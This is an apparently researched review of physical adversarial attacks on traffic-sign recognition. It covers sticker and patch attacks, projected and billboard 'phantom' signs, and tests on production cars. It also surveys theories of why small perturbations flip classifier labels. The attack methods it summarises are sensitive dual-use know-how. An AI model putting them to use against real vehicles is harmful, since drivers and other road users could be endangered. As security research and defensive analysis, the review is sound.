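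Lighting affected the attack's success more than geometry did. When the researchers left out the colour adjustment for lighting, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. A digital test that ignores lighting lets the attacker use stronger contrast than the patch would usually have on a real sign. There is no simple correction for this, because the shapes that were easiest to attack as drawings were not consistently the easiest in photographs.

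Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. This applies most clearly to small patches and to success rates from simple digital simulations. The physical tests of 2018 used much larger changes, so they don't conflict with this conclusion. The benchmark assumes a 36-inch octagon, on which the smallest patch covers about 9 percent of the face and the largest pair of patches about 37 percent. That pair, which the researchers compare to the stickers in the 2018 detector attack, succeeded on more than 80 percent of photographed signs on average.

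Training on patched images lowered the smallest patch's average success rate on Faster R-CNN from 39.2 to 5.1 percent, though the largest pair of patches still succeeded 53.6 percent of the time. The patches came from existing attack methods, and a better method might succeed more often. When the team computed a separate patch for each sign, the smallest patch's success rate on the retrained Faster R-CNN rose to 16 percent.

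The same caution applies to more recent digital results, including those of Zimmer and colleagues, who used infrared patterns to hide nearly every sign from a detector. The REAP results are a reason to expect a lower success rate on varied real signs, but we can't tell from them how much lower, particularly for an attack that uses light instead of a printed patch.

### Which part of the objection stands

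In their 2017 papers, researchers doubted that a fixed pattern could fool a detector throughout a car's approach. ShapeShifter showed that one could, at least at low speed in a parking lot. The narrower finding, that stickers computed for a classifier of cropped images didn't fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, still holds, because the sticker team got its detector results with new patterns.

The objection also holds for small changes. Every successful physical attack described here used a large, visible pattern, and weaker patterns usually failed. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, argues that visible patterns are hard to avoid on road signs because the perturbation has to be large enough for the camera to record, and any large change stands out against a sign's plain, uniform design.

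*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the altered stop signs were "far from subtle", and that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Carmakers already have to plan for missing signs, since stop signs also blow over in the wind. This weakens the case for treating altered signs as a special danger. However, a readable sign with stickers might stay in place longer than a covered one, because human drivers would still stop and might not report it.

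The value of a majority vote is also uncertain. Outdoors, YOLO v2 still detected the stickered sign in 84 of 230 frames. A car that required detections in a majority of frames would have ignored the sign, while one that required only a few consecutive detections might have stopped. But Eykholt and colleagues noticed that many detections came as the sign was leaving the picture, when a car would have had almost no distance left to brake.

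## Tests on production cars and records from the road

Outsiders can't inspect a carmaker's sign-recognition software. Researchers who test a production car usually learn only which sign, if any, appears on its dashboard, so they can't tell how close a failed attack came to working. They also have to compute their attack patterns on another model and hope the patterns work on the car too.

### The first success on a commercial system

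In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International's automotive security unit reported what they believed was the first physical adversarial attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They altered speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not recognise other kinds.

They trained classifiers on the speed limit signs in GTSRB and computed changes that would make a classifier read one limit as another. Their program averaged the loss over many viewing conditions, as the sticker team's did, but drew new random conditions at every step. It also penalised any colour other than grey, so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage on a black and white sign.

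The team expected fewer than 5 percent of such signs to fool the car, and full-size signs are expensive to print, so they first tested about 1,500 computed signs on a television screen. They photographed the screen from various distances and angles and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier from more than 90 percent of the positions where it could read the clean version, then chose a smaller set by eye and printed it.

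On a test track in the Negev desert, the researchers drove past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. The system either reported the speed limit the team had chosen or froze for about a minute. The researchers had no access to the software and could not find out why it froze.

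The 40 percent figure covers signs that had already passed a demanding test, so a typical computed sign would probably do worse. The team also counted an attack as failed if the system ignored the sign, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence. But ignoring a stop sign is dangerous, and studies of hiding attacks count it as a successful attack.

### Colour and outline on commercial cameras

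In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a Mobileye 630 PRO on speed-limit signs with altered colours and shapes. The device is a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. They projected the signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device recognised the signs in every colour scheme they tried, including black and white. It did not recognise the speed limit on any of seven other outlines, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star.

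When Nassi and colleagues tested the device with invented speed limits, its reading depended on the number as well as the sign's shape, although they conclude that it considers only shape. The device displayed 80 for a sign reading 88, 70 for 71 and 60 for 69, but nothing for 27 or 43. It displayed 110 for both 180 and 190, and nothing for 150, 160 or 170. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting whether a non-standard sign would produce a wrong reading or none.

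This camera was much less sensitive to colour than most of the research networks in the digital tests. But the experiment covered one device and one family of signs, and a red octagon might have given a different result.

The only comparable demonstration with a stop sign changed the colour at the camera. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), researchers stuck a plain red film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car failed to detect a stop sign. A red film also makes white letters look red, which removes much of the contrast between the word and the paint, so the result doesn't prove that the car relied on redness. The colour negatives in the digital tests had the same problem.

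### Three published attacks on four cars

The largest test of hiding attacks on production cars is a study UC Irvine announced in 2025. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found only two earlier studies that tried hiding or appearing attacks with patches or posters on a commercial system, each on a single vehicle model.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 could recognise stop signs, C3 and C4 speed limits, and C2 both.

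The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests:

- RP2, in the version that the sticker team designed for detectors in 2018
- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019)
- FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had also worked on one unnamed commercial car

None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the research models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within about three percentage points of the published success rates, and SIB did better than the original. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on cars.

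The researchers computed three attacks on each of two models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each pair of car and sign. There were five pairs, with C2 counted twice because it recognised both stop and speed limit signs, so there were 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), in afternoon sun on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed every clean sign.

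| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67 percent) worked. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. FTE had the highest transfer success rate in the original papers, at 89.8 percent, but failed in all ten of its combinations.

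Wang and colleagues compare the 6.67 percent with the transfer rates in the three original papers, which average 51.6 percent. The original rates mostly measure how often an attack worked on individual video frames, while the 6.67 percent is based on whole drives past the sign. That overall figure also depends on the mix of signs. For stop signs alone, two of 12 combinations worked, or 17 percent.

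Three runs are also too few to rule out attacks that work some of the time. An attack that succeeds on half of all drives would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues think more runs would be unlikely to change the results, because all three runs agreed in every combination and the car had many chances to detect the sign on each run. More runs would have taken so long that the sunlight would have changed.

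The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by all five possible brands, although the team tested one model each from four of them. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much smaller.

### Spatial memorisation

While investigating why so many attacks had failed, the researchers noticed that some cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking also keeps an object in memory when detection briefly fails, but typically for no more than three seconds.

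To test for spatial memorisation, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. A car with this feature would keep displaying a stop sign until it passed that point, or would display a new speed limit on passing it.

C1 never retained the sign, while C2, C3 and C4 retained it in every run, even when it had been visible for only one second and gone for a full minute.

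The design makes sense for a driver, who still has to stop when a passing lorry blocks the camera's view of a stop sign. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, so C2, C3 and C4 had to store it until the car reached the sign and then display it.

### How memory changes the odds

A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once. To hide a real sign, an attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make a false sign appear, an attack has to work only once. If h(i) is the probability that a hiding attack works at the i-th chance, and a(i) is the same for an appearing attack, then over m independent chances

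P(sign stays hidden) = h(1) × h(2) × … × h(m)

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a(1)) × (1 − a(2)) × … × (1 − a(m))

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time keeps the sign hidden throughout 0.9¹⁰ of approaches, or about 35 percent. An appearing attack that works only 10 percent of the time makes a sign appear at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of approaches, or about 65 percent. With five chances and a 50 percent success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds on about 3 percent of approaches and the appearing attack on about 97 percent.

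The number of chances depends on the car's speed:

m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store a detection. The parked-car test shows that one second is enough, though the minimum may be shorter. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car has about 13 chances to store a detection at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each chance would succeed on about 24 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 79 percent at 30 mph. The team drove slowly on the parking roof for safety, which may have made the three cars with memory harder to fool than they would be on a street.

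The formulas also assume that the results at different distances are independent, which is doubtful. A sign looks nearly the same from 20 metres as from 19, so an attack that works at one distance will probably work at the next. If the results at all ten distances always agreed, the 90 percent hiding attack would succeed on 90 percent of approaches. The true figure is probably between 35 and 90 percent. By the same reasoning, the true figure for the appearing attack is probably between 10 and 65 percent.

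Wang and colleagues also printed the attacks and measured how often each one hid a stop sign from the research model it was designed for. They then used the formula to estimate each attack's success during a car's whole approach to the sign, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
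| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for a whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 and FTE have similar estimates but could affect a car very differently. With FTE, the model detected the sign in almost every frame at 15 to 20 metres, far enough away for a car at 30 mph to stop. RP2 usually hid the sign until the car was within about 15 metres, which is close to the sticker team's minimum stopping distance for that speed. RP2's low estimate understates the danger because the formula counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign before passing it, even at 8 metres, when it is too late to stop.

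### What memory does not explain

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may partly explain the low success rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because C1 had no such memory for stop signs and still wasn't fooled by any of the six patterns. C2 did have it, and was the only car that an attack fooled. Its memory didn't help because RP2 and SIB each hid the sign for the entire approach, so the car had no detection to store.

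C2 also stored speed limits the same way as stop signs, but only its stop-sign recognition failed. The difference may lie in the detection models, their training images, or the confidence required to report a sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might tune a system to avoid false alarms, or still be using an older design, but they could not examine the software. Maps can't have helped the cars, because no map would include a temporary sign in a rooftop car park.

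When one model in a car misses a sign, another might detect it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test vehicle that ran two models on its camera images, an object detector and a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. The researchers printed a stop sign with the ShapeShifter method and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model found it both times. The pattern targeted only the detector, so one computed against both models might work better. The vehicle was a research platform, and the experiment doesn't show whether C1 or any other production car combines models in this way.

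### False signs on production cars

If spatial memorisation favours appearing attacks, they should work better than hiding attacks on production cars. Later tests by Ma and colleagues fit that prediction. They printed DiffSign images and drove two cars from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, with the image either straight ahead or off to the side. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a children-crossing sign for the other. The team cleared the car's memory between runs so that one success could not carry over to the next, and a person in the back seat watched the displays. The displays showed the false sign on 97 percent of runs.

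The paper doesn't report the total number of runs, but 97 percent would fit 29 successes out of 30. The two cars were also tested in a different study from C1 to C4, with different signs and a newer attack method, so memory is only one of several possible reasons for the higher success rate.

Memory may have contributed little to this result. The false speed limit worked on a research detector in 97.7 percent of frames in sunlight, so it could have fooled a car without memory. A better test would use a false sign that works in perhaps one frame in ten and compare cars with and without memory. The tests did not include a false stop sign, partly because one of the two cars could not recognise stop signs. Ma and colleagues argue that memory could also make their false stop sign reliable at night, when it worked in only 47.8 percent of frames, but they did not test this on a car.

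Other experiments suggest that driver-assistance systems can react to a sign they detect only very briefly. The Mobileye camera displayed a projected speed limit after a tenth of a second. When Nassi and colleagues used a drone to project a false sign during a city drive, the camera reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, researchers there could also trigger Tesla's driver-assistance system by inserting a few frames of a road sign into a billboard's video.

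Printed advertisements have also caused false sign detections. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers attached advertisements to a car and followed it with a Mobileye 630 PRO. The device identified one advertisement as a 30 km/h sign and apparently mistook a number printed on a lottery advertisement for a 50 km/h sign. The tests covered one older device, and displaying a wrong speed limit is less serious than braking in error.

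A false stop sign will only make a car stop if the car also detects it early enough. In Ma and colleagues' driving simulator tests, the car stopped for the DiffSign image in all ten trials and never stopped for images made by three earlier methods. They explain that the car detected those images only at short range, which left too little time to affect its driving. A single detection may still be enough to show a sign on the dashboard, even if it comes too late to change what the car does.

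### Misreadings without an attacker

Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, warns that the car may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow down unexpectedly. The car may also miss a sign behind a tree, beyond a hill or in bright light, and may not stop for temporary signs at roadworks. The feature relies mainly on cameras but also uses GPS and map data, which might help when something hides a sign at a familiar junction, but Tesla warns that even its latest maps don't include every stop sign.

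Drivers have reported several such errors. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Model 3 that repeatedly braked hard on a stretch of road with no junction. Its owner, Andy Weedman, traced the problem to a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign. Futurism also reported the case, and a press report in the AI Incident Database says Weedman posted a video of the car stopping there.

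The car mistook a picture of a stop sign on that billboard for an instruction to traffic. A classifier that labelled the cropped picture "stop" would have been right. To avoid the mistake, the car would have needed information from outside the crop, such as the sign's size, its position or the rest of the billboard. Tests on cropped images can't measure whether a car uses that information. Training a classifier to cope with altered colours or stickers wouldn't have solved the problem, because nobody had altered the sign.

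The evidence for a second well-known case is weaker. In 2020, a Burger King advertising campaign showed a Tesla slowing down, apparently because it had mistaken the restaurant's sign for a stop sign. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) reported the claim with some scepticism because it came from an advertiser. The OECD's incident database entry, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), presents the misreading as fact and records no harm. But its summary is labelled "AI generated", and the entry doesn't independently confirm what happened.

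Carscoops reports that a Tesla owner blamed a stop sign about 60 percent larger than normal for making his car slow down too early. He suggested that the car had estimated the sign to be 60 percent closer than it was. If the car used only the sign's apparent size, the estimate would have been about 38 percent too close, since 1/1.6 is 0.625, and would have put a sign 50 metres away at about 31 metres. Others in the same discussion doubted that Tesla's cameras worked this way, and nobody confirmed the cause.

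These reports can't show how often production cars misread signs. They also probably overrepresent false detections relative to missed signs, because an owner whose car brakes for no reason will notice and may post a video, while a driver who brakes for a stop sign the car has missed may not realise anything went wrong. None of the reports involves a faded or worn stop sign, so they provide no evidence on whether ordinary wear has caused an error on the road.

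None of these experiments or reports links a crash to an adversarially altered sign. The successful attacks on production cars took place in researchers' tests, and the misreadings that drivers reported involved ordinary signs and advertisements. Such a crash could still have happened without being recognised, because an investigator could identify the cause only by examining the sign and finding out what the car had detected.

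## Why a small change can flip the label

In 2013, Szegedy's team reported that invisible changes to an image could flip a network's label, but they offered only an analogy to explain it. They suggested that the images a network gets wrong might be scattered among possible images as rational numbers are among irrational ones, close to every picture but too rare to turn up in a test set. Later researchers have attributed the effect to the way small changes add up across a large input, to patterns in the training images, to the number of those images, or to the way a network stores what it has learned, and several of these explanations can be true at once.

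### Many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. Adding a perturbation δ moves the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the most harmful perturbation moves every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their explanation on this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A 32 × 32 colour crop has 3,072 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each input can change by an ε of 8/255, about 3 percent of the colour range, the score can move by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a stop sign, that change can lower the classifier's confidence from 70 percent to 47 percent.

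Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have a size of 0.01, the noise typically changes the score by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than a change chosen to match the signs of the weights. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy camera images but still be fooled by someone who knows those signs.

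A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like one over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If so, one step along the slope of the loss J should be enough to fool it:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by a small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. On CIFAR-10, a single step with ε = 0.1 made a convolutional network mislabel 87 percent of images, with an average confidence of 96.6 percent in the wrong labels. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a simple linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The paper presents the success of such a simple method as its main evidence that networks fail because they are too linear, contrary to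 the earlier guess that they are too non-linear.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's basic assumption directly. Many networks divide image space into a large number of small regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This finding rules out exact linearity, but the paper's conclusion that it falsifies the basic assumption seems too strong. Neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, so a score can change almost steadily along a path that crosses many of them.

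### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that although more inputs give the attacker a larger total change to the score, the clean score is also a sum over all the inputs and grows with them. If both grow at the same rate, larger pictures are no easier to attack.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Each had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Fooling them on 99 percent of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size, although the larger pictures had 51 times as many pixels. Enlarging a picture adds hardly any new information, so the test covers cases like a distant stop sign 25 pixels wide that a program stretches to 224, but not pictures in which each extra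 pixel adds information.

Linearity isn't enough for a small change to flip the label either. Tanay and Griffin created two classes of images whose left half was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To change its answer, they had to shift the right half past mid-grey towards the other class's colour, which would have changed a person's answer too.

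One explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to cut this sheet in the right place, but it can cut at a steep or a shallow angle. If the angle is very shallow, the boundary runs close to the sheet, so a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

Suppose a is +1 for stop signs and −1 for other signs, and b is a detail unrelated to the label, perhaps a slight tint in one corner, that stays within ±0.01. A classifier that labels an image a stop sign when a + 50b is positive gets every training image right, because 50b stays within ±0.5. But lowering b from 0 to just below −0.02 changes a stop sign's label. A classifier that uses a alone changes its label only if a falls by more than 1. Both classifiers have the same test accuracy, because no test image has a b as low as −0.02.

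A classifier can put a large weight on b when it overfits a few odd training images. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, a strong penalty on large weights made adversarial perturbations much larger and more visible, while a weak penalty allowed the strongest attacks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary.

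### Useful patterns that people don't see

In the tilted example, the detail b was useless for telling signs apart. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attackers mostly exploit patterns that are useful.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

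E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature points to the true label on average in ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in favour of the true label and an attacker can push it 0.8 the other way. Under attack, it averages −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Standard training can lead a model to rely on such a feature because using it lowers the loss.

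Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. The redness of a stop sign is robust if no pixel may change by more than 3 percent, but not if the attacker may paint the sign blue.

To show that such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with the wrong labels. They added a small perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network would classify it as a different class they had chosen, then labelled the image as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on clean images with true labels.

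| Training images | CIFAR-10 | A subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. If every training image of a dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call clean dogs cats. To label clean images correctly, it has to rely on the faint patterns in the perturbation, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats.

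This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar images pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with one network. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

The features a classifier uses may not belong to the objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether they are real properties of the world or artifacts. The sticker team's German classifier was trained on images from a mix of cameras, which could have produced an artifact that helped the model classify images in that dataset but was no use on the road.

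### The objections in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work in August 2019, with the team's replies. Three of the comments are relevant to what the wrong-label experiment proves.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations had carried faint traces of ordinary, visible features into the new training set. To test this, he trained a classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. With the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so part of the result in the table's second row probably comes from features that aren't fragile. With the consistently relabelled images, it reached 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the third row's result is much less open to this objection.

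Wallace (2019) reports in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy, and had it label its own training images. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7 percent on the clean test set. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the second network partly copies the first. Ilyas's team answered that the features are exactly what passes between the networks, and that copying useless features would not have produced a good classifier.

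In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found perturbations that exploit no useful pattern. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same images, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained network 0.8 percent, compared with 99.6 and 52.1 percent for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment with these perturbations, accuracy on clean images was 2.5 percent, against 23.7 percent with the ordinary attack. A network can therefore have weaknesses of its own that don't correspond to anything in the data.

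Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after its first pass through the data, and it became fragile through the combination of wrong labels and long training.

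In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that fixing a network's bugs won't make it robust as long as the dataset contains useful but fragile patterns, because the network can still learn those patterns. This claim is well supported. It is also narrower than two claims they say they did not mean to make: that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and that these examples come purely from the dataset.

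### Too few examples

A robust classifier may also need far more training images than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has d numbers. A coin toss decides the label y, +1 or −1, and the example is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is a fixed list of d numbers with a length of √d, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4).

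For ordinary accuracy, one example is enough. The classifier uses that example, times its label, as its weights, and makes at most 1 percent errors. For robustness to changes of up to ε in every number, the required number of examples n lies between

c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The upper limit comes from a method that works, averaging the examples. The lower limit holds for every possible learning method, so no cleverer network could get around it.

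The sum from the linear account shows where the gap comes from. Suppose d = 3,072, every number averages +1 on stop signs and −1 on other signs, and σ is 3.7. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 3.1. This noise cancels on clean images, where the score averages about 3,070 with a spread of about 800, so errors are very rare. But an attacker who changes every number by a third, much less than the noise already does, can shift the score by more than 3,100 (3,072 × 3.1 / 3). After 100 examples, the noise in the weights has averaged out and their typical size is 1, so the same attack shifts the score by only about 1,000 and leaves it well above zero. The extra examples hardly improve accuracy on clean images because it was already nearly perfect.

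The proof relies on independent noise in each number, but neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other. This is one reason Tanay and Griffin could enlarge their digits without making them easier to attack. For evidence outside the model, Schmidt and colleagues point to CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network could fit almost all of its perturbed training images but got only 47 percent of perturbed test images right, as one would expect if the dataset were too small.

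In their second artificial dataset, the need for extra data depends on the classifier. Every number in the dataset is +1 or −1, roughly like black and white pixels, and each matches its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every input to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, because rounding removes small changes. Rounding wouldn't help against a sticker, which can turn a white pixel fully black.

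*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, discusses the Gaussian result alongside others in which a robust model also needs more parameters, and concludes that robustness requires a lot of data and many parameters.

### More features than dimensions

The newest of the main explanations concerns how a network represents features internally. Each layer describes an image with a fixed number of values, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of those values. A layer with 300 values has room for 300 directions at right angles to each other. The network can represent more features than that by using directions at other angles, but the features then overlap, which is called superposition.

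The overlap causes interference. If features have activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i

Three features in two dimensions can sit 120 degrees apart, so that each lowers the reading of the other two by half its own strength. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "stop" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 moves the "stop" reading by 0.5. The small changes add up as they do in the linear account, with internal features in place of pixels.

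Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. The rarer each feature was in the training data, the more features the network packed in and the more vulnerable it generally became, except for one dip in vulnerability where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced this packing, or superposition. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so on ResNet-18, a standard photograph classifier, they could test only whether robust training lowers it. They measured this indirectly, using a second network that rebuilds a layer's numbers from a few features at a time. It was more accurate for the robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may be the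 primary cause of adversarial examples, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that it is one cause.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable. They used small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks that a standard program found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. Between networks with differently arranged features, 5 percent of attacks transferred, and the rate rose to 98 percent as the arrangements became alike. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, which is another reason networks trained on similar images share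 weaknesses.

It is unclear how much of this applies to sign classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues note that a photograph classifier may have to separate 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, which forces the classes to overlap. IDSIA's sign network had 300 numbers for 43 classes, so its last layer did not force them to overlap. Overlap could still arise in earlier layers, or because a penalty on large weights leaves part of the space unused.

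*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the one about fragile features. In its experiments, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks did, and the dropped features had interfered more than those that remained. The paper proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

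### How data and model act together

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let "red" have the value 2 and "octagon" the value 1 on every stop sign, and let both be 0 on everything else. The score is 2r + o, where r and o are the weights, and the program outputs "stop" when the score is above 0.5. The training target for stop signs is a score of 1.

Any weights with 2r + o = 1 are perfect on this data, including (0.5, 0), which ignores the shape, and (0, 1), which ignores the colour. The training method decides between them. If it prefers the smallest sum of squared weights, it settles on r = 0.4 and o = 0.2. Ordinary step-by-step training from zero ends there too, because each step raises the two weights in proportion to their inputs, 2 to 1. A colourless octagon then scores 0.2 and the program misses it, while a red disc scores 0.8 and passes for a stop sign.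 Other choices produce other failures:

| Choice | r | o | Colourless octagon | Red disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2, missed | 0.8, accepted |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0.5 | 0 | 0, missed | 1, accepted |
| Red input divided by 4 beforehand | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8, recognised | 0.2, rejected |
| Colourless stop signs added to the data | 0 | 1 | 1, recognised | 0, rejected |

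The middle two rows change only the model or its preprocessing, and the last row changes only the data. Removing the colour input, as Sermanet and LeCun did, gives the same weights as the last row without any new images. Both classifiers then miss a red stop sign if snow over its corners hides the octagon.

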